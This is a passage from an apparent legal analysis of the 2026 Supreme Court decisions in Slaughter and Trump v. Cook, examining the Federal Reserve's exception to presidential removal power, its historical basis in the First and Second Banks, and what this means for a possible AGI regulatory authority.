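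The law firm Gibson Dunn says in *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) that the category may also include legislative-branch agencies. One possible test is the case of Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress. The Trump administration tried to remove her, and the justices put off the dispute until they had decided *Slaughter* and *Cook*. The next day they let her stay in her job for now, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026). They added that this was "not a ruling on the merits", as IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026) reported, so the order does not show that legislative-branch agencies are exempt.

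The majority also left open the second exception that Kavanaugh raised at oral argument, for specialist courts such as the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims. Sotomayor welcomed this but could not see the reason for it. The majority had classed the FTC's in-house judging as executive power, and a Tax Court judge also decides disputes under federal statutes. Perhaps the difference is that the Tax Court does not write the rules or bring the cases, but Roberts did not say so.

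This may offer little protection to an agency that mostly judges cases. The MSPB mostly decides appeals, much like a court. Yet the day after *Slaughter*, the justices refused to review a ruling that upheld the dismissal of one of its members, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reported. The refusal set no precedent, but it left the ruling against her in place.

Finally, the majority did not settle whether Congress can protect inferior officers from dismissal. *United States v. Perkins* (1886) let Congress protect some of them, and *Slaughter* did not overrule it. The Congressional Research Service thinks the new reasoning puts such protection in doubt, along with protection for administrative law judges and perhaps ordinary civil servants. At the argument, the Government did not deny that the "logic" of its position extended to inferior officers. Even if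 the President could fire the head of an AGI authority, it would therefore be uncertain whether Congress could protect the scientists under that head who test the systems.

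## What did Trump v. Cook protect, and how firmly?

Lisa Cook joined the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in 2022 and a year later received a full term, which runs until 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter online accusing her of mortgage fraud on two loans from the summer of 2021, before she joined the Board. According to Justice Thomas, Cook borrowed $203,000 for a property in Michigan and, two weeks later, $540,000 for one in Georgia, and each time she told the lender that the property would be her main home for a year. Lenders often give better terms on a main home, and lying to get them can be a crime.

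Less than half an hour after Pulte's post, Trump wrote online, "Cook must resign, now!!!" On 25 August he sent her a dismissal letter, writing that she "may have made false statements" to lenders and that her conduct showed at least gross negligence. In the Fed's 111 years, no President had tried to fire a governor. Cook denied committing fraud and sued three days after the letter.

On 9 September a trial judge issued a preliminary injunction, an order that kept Cook in office while the lawsuit continued. The judge thought that "cause" covered only a governor's conduct in office, and that the Constitution's guarantee of due process entitled Cook to a hearing. An appeals court left the order in force by 2–1. The Government asked the Supreme Court to stay the order, and on 29 June 2026 the justices refused by 5–4.

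Chief Justice Roberts wrote the Supreme Court's opinion, which Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh and Jackson joined in full. Thomas, Alito and Barrett each wrote a dissent, and Gorsuch joined Alito's. To get a stay, the Government had to show that it would probably win the case. It argued that courts cannot review a President's finding of cause, that almost any concern about a governor counts as cause, and that no court may keep a dismissed governor in office during a lawsuit. Roberts thought that accepting any one of them would in effect replace for-cause protection with removal at will. The majority rejected all three arguments but refused the stay on the narrower ground that Trump had not given Cook a proper chance to answer the charge.

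### What counts as "cause", and who decides

The Government argued that Congress had left the question of cause to the President alone, but admitted that a court could step in if a President named no cause at all. Roberts said this admission undercut its argument, because a court cannot tell whether a President has named a cause without deciding what the statute means by "cause". He accepted that only the President can choose to dismiss a governor, short of impeachment, and that Congress could have kept the courts out but had not.

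The two sides defined "cause" very differently. The Government argued that it meant any concern about a governor's "conduct, ability, fitness, or competence", but not a disagreement over policy. A President could nearly always find such a concern. Cook argued that the word was shorthand for the grounds that other statutes listed in 1935, such as neglect of duty and malfeasance, and that private conduct before taking office could therefore never qualify.

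Roberts found the Government's test too lenient and Cook's too strict. Congress had used a term from judge-made common law, under which a cause had to be substantial and show unfitness for the particular job. The Fed's job depends on both being and appearing independent, so he required a "substantial threshold". Courts should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. They should also ask whether the charge truly implies unfitness or is a way to get a "more congenial" replacement, a phrase from an 1879 New York case.

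A governor who took a bribe from a bank would clearly fail this test and one with an old parking fine would clearly pass, but the allegation against Cook is harder to judge. Proven fraud would be serious, and a bank regulator's honesty with lenders is relevant to the work, but the loans were private and came before her appointment. The majority did not decide whether such fraud would be enough to justify removal. It rejected the definition that excludes all conduct before taking office, so a President may still search a governor's past for grounds. Judges will review those grounds deferentially, although Roberts added that they need not be naive about them.

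This threshold may not apply to other agencies with the same statutory wording. *Collins* had treated "for cause" as weaker protection than the FTC's formula, and Thomas relied on that in his dissent. Roberts read the phrase more strongly by tying it to the Fed's "unique historical status and role". If Congress protected the heads of an AGI authority from removal except "for cause", a court could read the phrase more weakly, so Congress would do better to define the permitted grounds itself.

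### The right to answer the charge

Section 242 does not mention notice or a hearing. Roberts inferred both requirements from the combination of a fixed term and the words "for cause". In 1901 and 1903, the Court had written that "notice and hearing are essential" before the removal of an officer with a fixed term. Roberts presumed that Congress knew this when it wrote the Federal Reserve Act in 1913.

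The required procedure is modest. The President must give the governor some explanation of the evidence, some way to respond and a deadline. An exchange of documents may be enough, and the governor has no right to a trial or a meeting with the President. President Taft set up a formal "committee of inquiry" before dismissing two members of a customs board, which Roberts cited as an example of more than the law requires. As a fallback, the Government argued that Trump's social media post had given Cook notice. Roberts replied that the post did not state a clear charge or invite an answer.

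Thomas objected that the old sentence about notice was dictum, since the officers in both cases had lost. He also showed that Congress could require a hearing explicitly, as it did for the NLRB in July 1935, a month before it restored the Fed's clause. These are good points, and the majority did rely heavily on one sentence. But the Government had conceded that the same sentence was binding for statutes that list specific causes, and the Government had no convincing reason to follow only half of it.

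Because the majority found this right in the statute, it did not decide whether the Constitution also guarantees a hearing. Congress could therefore change the procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) points out that Congress could specify how a hearing must work or eliminate the hearing.

### Staying in office during the lawsuit

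The majority in *Cook* also partly answered a question that *Slaughter* left open: whether courts can do more for a wrongly dismissed officer than award back pay. Historically, courts of equity, which issued injunctions, could not settle who was entitled to a public office, but they could protect the person who held it while another court decided. Roberts concluded that a judge may keep a governor in office during a lawsuit if the governor will probably win and meets the other usual conditions for an injunction.

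The ruling matters in practice because Cook's lawsuit has already lasted more than a year. Thomas objected that the Court had never upheld an injunction against a President's removal of an executive officer. Roberts's historical argument fits best when the official still holds the post, as Cook did. A governor the White House had locked out for months might have a harder case.

### The constitutional passage

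The Government did not challenge the constitutionality of the governors' protection, but Thomas did. He argued that the Board exercises executive power, so under *Slaughter* the President must be able to dismiss its members at will. The Fed's constitutional position now rests mainly on the two paragraphs Roberts wrote in reply.

In his first sentence, he wrote that the majority disagreed with Thomas, and that the founders had too. He took his description of the founders from *Myers*, even though that decision had favoured the President. He explained that they held this view because they knew from experience that even a suspicion of political interference with money could be disastrous. Earlier in the opinion, he had described how Congress printed so much money to pay for the Revolutionary War that its currency became almost worthless.

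Roberts next wrote that the founders guaranteed the First Bank's independence from the President, and that their successors did the same for the Second. He then claimed that this independence let both banks act as the "great regulating wheel" of the early financial system. He was answering Thomas's argument that the early banks regulated nobody and held no government power. He ended the paragraph by placing the Federal Reserve in the same lineage.

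In the second paragraph, Roberts admitted that the Fed is more powerful than its predecessors. He did not think this mattered, because a central bank need not be "trapped in amber". The phrase comes from *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), in which the Court upheld a law that disarms people under domestic-violence restraining orders, although the founders had no law quite like it. The Court held that a modern gun law does not need an exact historical match, as long as it is consistent with the principles behind the older laws.

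Roberts used the same method for the Fed. He said the principle behind the two Banks was freedom from political interference in monetary policy, and that the Fed keeps the founders' balance under modern conditions. He added that history is useful for giving content to the Constitution's undefined terms and is not an end in itself.

This passage relies mainly on the method borrowed from *Rahimi*, which here asks whether the Fed shares a principle with the two early Banks. The Fed passes that test, but it would fail one that compared their powers one by one, because neither early Bank could fine other banks or write rules for them. The result therefore depends on how broadly a judge states the principle. Roberts's version covers only monetary policy. A principle that some technical decisions are too important to leave to politicians would cover much of the federal government, including agencies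 that lost their protection the same day. Roberts did not explain how to choose between a narrow statement and a broad one.

He also never said that the governors lack executive power. Thomas therefore accused the majority of endorsing "a contradiction", since under *Slaughter* all executive power belongs to the President. The two paragraphs explain why the majority thinks the Fed deserves an exception, but not how the exception fits the rule.

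### The footnote on added powers

Roberts admitted on page 23 of the opinion that the Fed had grown more powerful, and he attached footnote 6 to that admission. The footnote says that the Court was upholding the Fed "as currently structured and with its existing enforcement authorities", and was not suggesting that Congress could give it additional regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy" (only remotely connected with it).

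The governors therefore keep their protection while using all the powers they have now. Thomas listed some of these powers: the Board can fine banks up to $1 million a day for breaking reporting rules, ban individuals from working in banking, and regulate debit-card fees. Debit-card fees have no obvious connection to interest rates, and Barrett asked whether powers like this one have the necessary connection to monetary policy or are simply "grandfathered in". The word "existing" suggests they are grandfathered in, because the majority never tried to connect each power to monetary policy.

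The footnote does not forbid new powers. A power close to monetary policy, such as a new kind of rule about bank reserves, would presumably be safe. It is unclear what a court would do if Congress added a power far from monetary policy. The court might strike down the new power, let the President direct the governors when they used it, or decide that the governors had lost their protection from removal altogether. Making the Fed the AGI authority would carry some risk of the last outcome, which would also expose interest rates to presidential control.

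### Should the Court have answered the question?

Barrett called the constitutional issue "in a league of its own" and thought the Court should not have decided it. The Government had waived the issue, so the parties had not briefed it, and the lower courts had assumed that the protection was valid. She thought the majority had settled a major question with a "conclusory analogy" to the early Banks, and that its answer was in serious tension with *Slaughter*. She also asked whether history might support other exceptions, but did not suggest any.

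Alito did not discuss waiver, but he agreed that the issue was not before the Court. He mainly complained that the lower courts had moved too fast and his own Court too slowly. The lawsuit was 21 days old when it reached the justices, and the record did not include Cook's mortgage applications. The Court then kept the case for nine months and ruled on several questions that no lower court had properly considered. Alito would have looked only at the trial judge's two reasons for the injunction, found both wrong, and granted the stay.

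In a separate concurrence, Kavanaugh gave a practical reason for deciding whether the Fed could remain independent after *Slaughter*. If the Court left that open, he wrote, people would wonder whether the President could fire several governors at once, and even temporary doubt might cause turmoil in the American and world economies. He would not risk this so that the justices could "further mull over" a question they had been considering for years. He also stressed that the Government itself had acknowledged the long tradition of independent monetary policy.

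The economic danger is a good reason to decide quickly, but it does not show that the protection is constitutional. Kavanaugh relied on the same history as Roberts for the constitutional point. Barrett has the better argument about ordinary practice, because a court is more likely to make mistakes when neither party argues against the result it reaches. Still, the majority created much of the urgency by deciding *Slaughter* the same day, and it would have been odd to issue that opinion and leave the Fed's position in doubt.

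Jackson joined the majority's legal reasoning, but in her concurrence she thought the Court could have avoided the problem by refusing the stay simply because the Government had shown no real harm from Cook's remaining in office.

### How secure is the precedent?

The votes in the two cases show how much support the Fed exception has:

| Justices | FTC protection (*Slaughter*) | Stay in *Cook* | Fed protection |
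|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Kavanaugh | Unconstitutional | Refuse | Constitutional |
| Sotomayor, Kagan, Jackson | Constitutional | Refuse | Constitutional |
| Barrett | Unconstitutional | Grant | No final view, but critical of the majority's reasoning |
| Alito, Gorsuch | Unconstitutional | Grant | No view |
| Thomas | Unconstitutional | Grant | Unconstitutional |

A lower court would probably reject the argument that the constitutional passage is dictum. An opponent of the exception could make that argument because the majority denied the stay on procedural grounds and could have treated the constitutional issue as waived. But Cook could have a statutory right to a hearing only if the statute was valid, so the majority had reason to answer Thomas. Roberts described the Court as "upholding the constitutionality" of the Fed, and the Congressional Research Service counts this among the holdings.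 Barrett wished the Court had said nothing about the issue, but she too treated it as settled.

A more serious weakness is that the Court was ruling on a stay, which involves predicting who will win. Roberts wrote in a footnote that this means resolving legal issues "at least tentatively", and a later Court hearing a fully argued appeal could use those words to reopen the question. But the constitutional passage itself has no such qualification, and since *Boyle* lower courts have had to follow the justices' interim rulings in similar cases.

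The result looks safe for now. Thomas is the only justice who has declared the Fed's protection unconstitutional. Even if Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett came to agree with him, they would need a fifth vote. A future administration would also have to ask the Court to end the protection and accept the likely reaction in financial markets. A change in the Court's membership is the most plausible threat.

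Fewer justices support the reasoning than the result. Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson would have protected the FTC as well, so they don't need a special rule for central banks. Kagan mocked the idea of such a rule in 2025. Only Roberts and Kavanaugh have voted both to end the FTC's protection and to keep the Fed's. If another body asks for an exception, those two will probably decide how far it extends.

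### Cook's case since June 2026

*Cook* made the governors' protection more secure, but Cook could still lose her seat. Roberts wrote that Trump was free to try again if he followed the proper procedure. Barrett thought this misread the injunction. It barred removal on "the grounds stated" in the August letter, which seemed to rule out mortgage fraud entirely as a ground for removing her. Roberts replied that the order blocked only the dismissal in that letter.

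Trump tried again to remove Cook. In early August the White House told her that he was considering firing her, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*. In September the Fed raised interest rates, although Trump had been calling for a cut. On 7 October he signed a memorandum creating a three-member "committee of inquiry", the same name Taft had used, to recommend whether there was cause to remove her. Trump explained that his job included "firing subordinates who cannot be trusted" (Rugaber, 2026, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*).

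The memorandum set a closed hearing of up to four hours at the White House for 5 November. Cook could submit written statements before and after it, according to The Dispute Index's *White House committee on firing Fed Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). One of the committee's three members is Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser. Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, complained that Hassett had already said the President had cause to fire her. Lowell also wrote that Cook would be at official meetings in Europe on the day of the hearing.

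The White House moved the hearing to 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*. On 6 November Cook and the Justice Department jointly asked the trial judge to pause the lawsuit, as Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) reported. Eleven days later Lowell announced that Cook would not attend. He called the committee "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision", according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The administration had already warned that the committee might hold her absence against her.

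If Trump dismisses Cook again, the complaint about bias may not win her the procedural argument. The majority required a chance to respond but not a neutral judge, and it accepted that a response might not change the President's mind. On paper, the committee offers more than the majority required, and a court might conclude that Cook passed up her chance to respond.

Cook's stronger argument is that the mortgage accusation is a pretext. Trump has repeatedly demanded lower rates, and he called for her resignation within minutes of the accusation. Her lawyers say she made an "inadvertent error" and described one of the properties as a vacation home in other documents. Prosecutors have not charged her. But if the evidence showed she had knowingly lied to a lender, a judge could find her unfit to supervise banks even while doubting Trump's motives. The majority did not say what a court should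 do when a President has both a valid cause and an improper motive.

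## How strong is the historical link to the First and Second Banks?

The Fed governors' constitutional protection from removal depends on the Fed's resemblance to the First and Second Banks of the United States, whose federal charters expired in 1811 and 1836. Any other body seeking an exception will need a historical precedent about as strong, so the closeness of that resemblance helps set the standard it must meet.

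### The early national banks

Roberts's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Cook* began even earlier, with the Bank of North America, which the Continental Congress chartered in 1781 after its paper money had collapsed. The Government owned part of the bank at first, but the directors answered only to private stockholders. The bank's national charter lapsed in 1789.

Roberts called this bank the country's "first *de facto* central bank". The legal scholar Lev Menand disputes the label in an essay on the decision, *The Federal Reserve Exception to the Slaughter Rule* (Just Security, 2026). When the bank opened, the country had no other chartered banks for it to oversee. Menand found the phrase mainly on Wikipedia and a bank lobby's website. An error here would do little harm to Roberts's constitutional argument, which relies on the two later banks.

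Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 for twenty years, at the urging of Treasury Secretary Alexander Hamilton. The Government supplied $2 million of the Bank's $10 million capital. Shareholders elected all 25 directors, who chose the Bank's president, and the President of the United States had no say. The Treasury Secretary could inspect the Bank's books, demand a statement every week and withdraw the Government's deposits at any time.

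The First Bank held the Government's money, paid its bills and lent to it. It also took deposits from the public and made ordinary commercial loans. People could pay federal taxes with its notes, so the notes circulated as money.

The First Bank could also influence how much other banks lent. State-chartered banks issued their own notes, which were promises to pay gold or silver on demand, and many ended up at the First Bank. When it wanted to slow lending, it took the notes back to the state banks and asked for coin. Paying out coin reduced a state bank's reserves, so it could issue fewer notes. If the First Bank kept the notes instead, the state banks could lend more freely. Bamzai and Nielson, in *Article II and the Federal Reserve*, quote a Philadelphia Reserve Bank history that calls this "a rudimentary monetary policy".

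Congress let the First Bank's charter expire in 1811, by one vote in each house. Financial trouble around the War of 1812 changed enough minds for Congress to charter the Second Bank in 1816, again for twenty years. The Government supplied $7 million of its $35 million in capital. The President now appointed five of the 25 directors, with Senate consent, and could remove them. Private stockholders elected the other twenty each year. John Sergeant, a congressman from Philadelphia, wondered whether it would be "a commercial bank, or a Government bank". The Government held a fifth of the stock and chose a fifth of the directors, which makes the five look like a large shareholder's representatives.

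Andrew Jackson distrusted banks, and rumours that the Second Bank had manipulated the economy to hurt him at the polls may have deepened his distrust. In 1832 he vetoed a bill to renew its charter. He objected that the Bank favoured the rich, and that Congress could not give a corporation control of the currency under a charter that Congress could not alter. He also decided to withdraw the Government's deposits. Treasury Secretary William Duane refused, so Jackson fired him. The Senate censured Jackson, but the Bank lost its federal charter in 1836. The country then had no central bank for 77 years.

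### The banks and the Federal Reserve compared

| | First Bank | Second Bank | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal charter or statute | 1791–1811 | 1816–1836 | Since 1913 |
| Ownership | Government 20%, private investors 80% | Government 20%, private investors 80% | Commercial banks own the twelve Reserve Banks; the Board is a public agency without shareholders |
| Choice of leaders | Shareholders elected all 25 directors | President appointed 5 directors; private stockholders elected 20 | President appoints all 7 governors; Reserve Bank presidents have 5 of the 12 votes on interest rates |
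| Whom the President could or can remove | Nobody | The 5 directors he appointed | The 7 governors, but only for cause |
| Power over other banks | Commercial pressure | Commercial pressure | Binding rules, inspections, fines and bans |
| Monetary role | Tightened or loosened credit through its own dealings | The same, with more capital and branches | Sets a target interest rate, trades securities and lends to banks |

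The Fed most resembles the early banks in its monetary role, but even there their tools differ. Bamzai and Nielson think the early banks influenced credit with much the same open-market tools as the Fed. But the First Bank could not buy federal government bonds, and trading government securities is the Fed's main way of influencing interest rates.

The row on removal is more awkward for the majority, because neither early bank had anything like for-cause protection. The President had no power over the private directors. He could remove the Second Bank's five public directors, and none of the opinions in *Cook* mentions any limit on his reasons. The Fed's governors are presidential appointees, like those five, but they have much of the private directors' independence, a combination that no one at either early bank had.

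### Hamilton and the "regulating wheel"

Roberts's best evidence is the report on a national bank that Hamilton sent to Congress in December 1790. Hamilton thought printing money was "so much easier than the laying of taxes" that a government in an emergency would nearly always print too much. He therefore wanted the bank under "a *private* not a *public* Direction". He expected investors with their own money at stake to resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies".

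The First Congress adopted Hamilton's plan, and his reasoning resembles the modern case for keeping interest rates away from politicians. Roberts did not invent the principle he found in this history. But Hamilton's solution was private ownership, whereas a public Board directs the Fed. In 1913, Carter Glass praised his proposed Board as "part of the Government itself". Congress relied on long terms and for-cause protection to do what Hamilton expected investors' self-interest to do. These methods differ but serve the same purpose, so Roberts needed a principle broad enough to cover both.

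Roberts's other main source was Eric Lomazoff's 2018 history, *Reconstructing the National Bank Controversy*. He took from it the phrase "great regulating wheel", which he used to answer Justice Thomas's claim that the early banks regulated nobody. The phrase was coined by Thomas Willing, the First Bank's first president. Menand replies in Just Security that Willing was describing commercial influence, and compares it to Apple's control over which apps it sells. The First Bank had the same right to demand coin as anyone else who held a state bank's notes, and was powerful because it held so many of them.

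Menand also points out that, according to Lomazoff's book, most scholars who have studied the question think the First Bank's monetary role developed unexpectedly after 1791. If so, the First Congress can't have made the Bank independent to protect that role, although it may well have wanted to stop the Government from printing too many notes.

The Second Bank is a better example for the majority. In 1811 Senator Henry Clay opposed renewing the First Bank's charter, complaining that the bank had gone beyond handling public revenue and had come "to influence all the great operations of credit, circulation, and commerce". By 1816 Clay had changed his mind, and President James Madison, who had also opposed the First Bank, encouraged the creation of the Second. Congress therefore knew in 1816 that a national bank could influence credit across the country, and it still left four-fifths of the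 directors outside the President's control. Roberts mentioned Madison's change of mind but not Clay's complaint, although the complaint is clearer evidence of what Congress knew.

### Thomas's reply

Thomas argued that the early banks had no sovereign power, meaning power that belongs only to a government, such as the power to make binding rules or punish people for breaking them. Hamilton had defended the First Bank by arguing that its powers would "only concern the disposition of its own property". If that was true, Congress took no executive power from the President by making the Bank independent, so the example can't show that Congress may give independence to officials who hold executive power.

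The legal record mostly supports Thomas. In *Bank of the United States v. Planters' Bank of Georgia* (1824), the Supreme Court wrote that a government that joins a corporation "lays down its sovereignty" in the corporation's dealings. Bamzai and Nielson found that leading legal treatises of the period likewise classed a bank with private shareholders as a private corporation, even if it served public purposes. Jackson, the Second Bank's main opponent, also described it as private.

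A modern test leads to a similar conclusion. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a case about Amtrak, the Court treated a corporation as part of the Government if Congress had created it for public goals and the Government kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The President appointed five of the Second Bank's 25 directors, but he appoints all seven Fed governors, who make up a majority of the FOMC.

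Thomas also argued that the people behind the Federal Reserve Act did not think they were continuing an American tradition. The banker Paul Warburg, whom Thomas called the Act's architect, wrote in 1907 that American banking was about as advanced as Europe's had been in the time of the Medicis. He admired Germany's central bank, the Reichsbank, as "the most perfect organization of its kind". Senator Nelson Aldrich, who worked with Warburg on a reform plan, also wanted a European-style central bank. Warburg later joined the Federal Reserve Board and wrote that the Act had "brought about a most radical change".

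These quotations are weaker evidence than Thomas suggested, because reformers often describe the system they want to replace as primitive, and the 1913 design kept some older features. Richardson (2026) calls the First and Second Banks "proto-central banks" and lists a limited corporate lifespan among the design choices of 1913, which recalls their twenty-year charters. Bamzai and Nielson thought that even Aldrich's plan, which Thomas presented as a European import, chose its leaders much as the Second Bank had. The plan would have created a single National Reserve Association with a fifty-year charter. Bankers would have elected at least 39 of its directors, who would have served with only four federal officials.

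But Congress did not adopt Aldrich's plan. The Democrats opposed it, and Woodrow Wilson, who won the presidency in 1912, insisted on a government board above private regional banks. Glass complained that Aldrich's version lacked "adequate governmental control". Congress could have chosen a plan that closely followed the early banks, but it put public officials in charge instead. The officials whom *Cook* protects sit on that board. This history supports Thomas's conclusion better than Warburg's remarks do.

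Thomas then listed the Board's powers. In 1913 it could make rules for commercial banks, examine their records, fix charges for clearing cheques, impose penalties, and suspend or remove officers of the Reserve Banks. Its later powers include overseeing bank holding companies and authorising people to act as law enforcement officers, as well as the daily fines, banking bans and control of debit-card fees. Bamzai and Nielson add that the Fed makes lenders disclose the cost of loans, and that in 2018 it fined Citigroup $8.6 million over mortgage paperwork.

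The early banks could do none of this. Roberts replied that the Fed is more powerful because it manages a more complex economy. That would explain a larger balance sheet or more staff, but a power to punish is different in kind from the First Bank's power over its debtors. The majority could not really argue that the Board has combined regulatory powers with removal protection for most of its history, because the majority had refused in *Slaughter* to let the FTC rely on a similarly long record.

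### What scholars make of the link

Bamzai and Nielson give the majority some support. Writing before *Cook*, they assumed the Court's removal cases were correct and asked which of the Fed's jobs the early banks had also done. They thought trading securities, lending to banks and moving money around the country had good historical precedents. They found none for inspecting banks for legal violations or for protecting consumers, and called both executive work. They thought some other jobs, such as keeping the financial system stable, could belong in either group depending on how the Fed did them.

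Bamzai and Nielson's conclusion was less reassuring for the Fed than this division suggests. Under *Collins*, a President who may remove an official because of some executive duties may remove that official altogether. A President could therefore threaten to remove governors over bank regulation to influence their votes on interest rates. They recommended moving the regulatory work to another body. *Can the Federal Reserve Be Split in Two?* (Tarullo 2025) examines whether such a separation could work. The majority in *Cook* protected the governors without requiring a separation, and Barrett cited Bamzai and Nielson's paper against the majority.

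Some scholars reject even the monetary half of the comparison. Steven Calabresi and Christopher Yoo argue that control of the money supply is a power of government, even if this was not obvious in 1791. They also doubt that a bank Congress abandoned can justify a modern agency. The two banks lasted only forty years in total, and voters re-elected the President who destroyed the second. Bamzai and Nielson reply that if the test is historical, modern ideas of government power should not decide it. They draw on Bamzai's finding, in *Tenure of Office and the Treasury* (2020), that few people considered creating currency a sovereign power when Congress set up the banks.

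Menand (2026), in *The Unitary Executive and the Federal Reserve*, concluded that none of the proposed ways to distinguish the Fed from other agencies works. If the justices wanted to save the Fed without giving up their theory of presidential power, their only viable option was *stare decisis*, the practice of following earlier decisions. This became much harder when the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the obvious precedent to follow.

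In his later essay, Menand argues that the majority compared the early banks with the wrong part of the Fed. The early banks lent money and held assets, as the Reserve Banks do, but the Board can do neither. In earlier work summarised in Just Money's *Current Scholarship*, he had compared the early banks with ordinary commercial banks such as JPMorgan Chase. The Reserve Banks and commercial banks are both private, so neither comparison supports an exception for a public board.

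Menand also suggests that the Board's true forerunner may be the Treasury Secretary. Hamilton wanted the Government to be able to inspect the First Bank whenever it saw fit, and Congress gave the Secretary some power to do so. The comparison is imperfect, because the Secretary could inspect one bank but couldn't write rules for the whole industry, yet the job was closer to bank supervision than anything the First Bank did. The Secretary also served at the President's pleasure. Jackson couldn't dismiss the Second Bank's president, but he did dismiss Treasury Secretary Duane, who held the Government's power over the Bank.

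Menand does not want Presidents to control the Fed. He thinks Congress may protect both the Fed and the FTC, and he uses the weak link to the early banks as evidence that *Slaughter* was wrong.

In the 2020 article *Is the Federal Reserve Constitutional?*, Christine Chabot proposed a different predecessor, the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which bought federal debt on the open market, much as the FOMC does. The commission avoids the main problem with the early banks as predecessors, because it was a public body doing public work. But the President could fire most of its members, and the Court rejected it as a precedent in *Collins* and again in *Slaughter*.

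Other writers defend the historical link. Menand credits the idea of a historical exception to Tarullo's *The Federal Reserve and the Constitution* (2024), which calls the Fed "perhaps the strongest candidate for a limiting case" in the Court's removal decisions. *An independent Fed protects the nation from political risk*, a Daily Journal column published before the ruling, makes the simplest version of the argument. It contends that the founders settled in 1791 that Congress could create a bank to serve the Government and keep it outside the President's control, and that nobody found this controversial.

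The historical link has some support. Madison argued that Congress had no power to create a bank, and Jefferson feared for the state banks, but Bamzai and Nielson report that the First Bank's critics did not claim that its structure violated Article II. However, the critics may have left out this objection because they saw the Bank as a private company, as Thomas says it was.

Desan (2026) argues that legislatures fought for control over the making of money because it protected their power to make law, and that national banking developed partly to keep that process away from the executive. On this account, the Fed's independence protects a power of Congress, whether or not the early banks were public bodies. The Constitution's text lends some support by giving Congress the power to coin money and regulate its value. But Desan applies the same reasoning to Congress's powers more generally,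 including the work of officials inside the executive branch. The majority could not have accepted all of that and still ruled against the FTC.

### What the record supports

The record supports the limited claim that in 1791 and 1816 Congress put banks with great influence over credit largely beyond the President's control, partly because of Hamilton's fear of political money-printing. It does not show that either Congress thought it could stop a President from dismissing a public official who regulates private businesses. Jackson's dismissal of Duane suggests that the Government's own powers over the banks stayed under presidential control.

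The history therefore fits the Reserve Banks well and the FOMC's work on interest rates fairly well, but it hardly fits the Board's regulatory work. Menand suspects that concern about financial markets influenced the decision more than history did. Kavanaugh openly worried about economic turmoil, which makes that plausible for at least one of the five votes.

The Court did not require the Fed to closely match the First and Second Banks. It accepted a 77-year gap, a change from private to public leadership, and regulatory powers that the early banks never had. Another agency could ask for the same leniency, but it would first have to find an institution from the early republic that did similar work outside the President's control.

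## Which features of the Federal Reserve does the exception depend on?

The Supreme Court has never listed the features of the Federal Reserve that justify the exception. In 2025 Justice Kagan said the exception had come "out of the blue", as Banking Dive reported. The majority has since explained it twice more, in *Slaughter* and *Cook*, and the explanations differ.

The exception can be read in four ways. It could depend on the Fed's descent from the early national banks, its control of monetary policy, its quasi-private structure, or a broader principle that some government work needs protection from politicians. The Fed arguably qualifies under all four readings, but another body might qualify under only one.

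The FTC lost its removal protection on the same day the Fed kept its own, so any reading of the exception that would also have protected the FTC can't be what the majority meant.

### Descent from the early banks

The majority mentioned the First and Second Banks in all three of its explanations. Kavanaugh, whose vote was necessary in *Cook*, wrote that the Fed's place in a tradition of central bank independence mattered most "for constitutional purposes." This reading also fits *Slaughter*, where Roberts relied heavily on the practice of the early Congresses and Presidents to decide what executive power includes.

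The Fed descends from the Second Bank only in the sense that it resembles it. It inherited no charter, staff or money from the bank, which had lost its federal charter 77 years before the Fed was created. A judge therefore has to decide which resemblances count. Justice Thomas instead grouped the Board of Governors with the independent regulatory commissions. He cited a 1941 history that called it the country's second such commission, after the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. On that view, the institutions most like the Board include the FTC.

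Roberts thought the important resemblances were the banks' influence over credit and their freedom from presidential control. Influence over credit is a function, so the descent reading depends partly on what the Fed does.

### Control of monetary policy

Roberts wrote in *Cook* that the principle behind the early banks was that "monetary policy should not be subject to political interference". In his footnote on added powers, he also measured any new power by how far it is from monetary policy. The Government's concession at oral argument was about monetary policy too.

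A role in monetary policy can't be enough on its own to qualify an agency for the exception. In her *Slaughter* dissent, Sotomayor asked whether every agency that influences monetary policy would qualify. The Treasury influences it whenever it chooses between selling short-term and long-term debt, because the choice affects interest rates. Yet nobody in these cases suggested that Congress could protect the Treasury Secretary from dismissal.

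This reading also doesn't explain why the governors keep their protection when they fine a bank or cap debit-card fees, work that is hard to describe as monetary policy. The Fed's role in monetary policy may explain why it has an exception, but the exception covers the governors' whole job.

A claimant could try to define the function more broadly. In his account of the financial panics between 1837 and 1907, Roberts listed what the country had lacked without a central bank: a lender of last resort, which lends to sound banks when they run short of cash; a currency that could expand to meet demand; and a way to stop small banks from lending more than they could afford. The last sounds much like bank supervision.

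That passage is background, though, and describes what a modern central bank does. According to Philadelphia Reserve Bank histories that Thomas quoted, the First and Second Banks did not regulate other banks or act as their lender of last resort. A body that claimed the exception because it performs those functions would resemble the Fed but not the First and Second Banks, which are the basis for the Fed's exception.

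### Quasi-private structure

In *Wilcox*, the Court called the Fed "uniquely structured" and "quasi-private" before it mentioned any history. Neither phrase appears in the two paragraphs of *Cook* that uphold the governors' protection.

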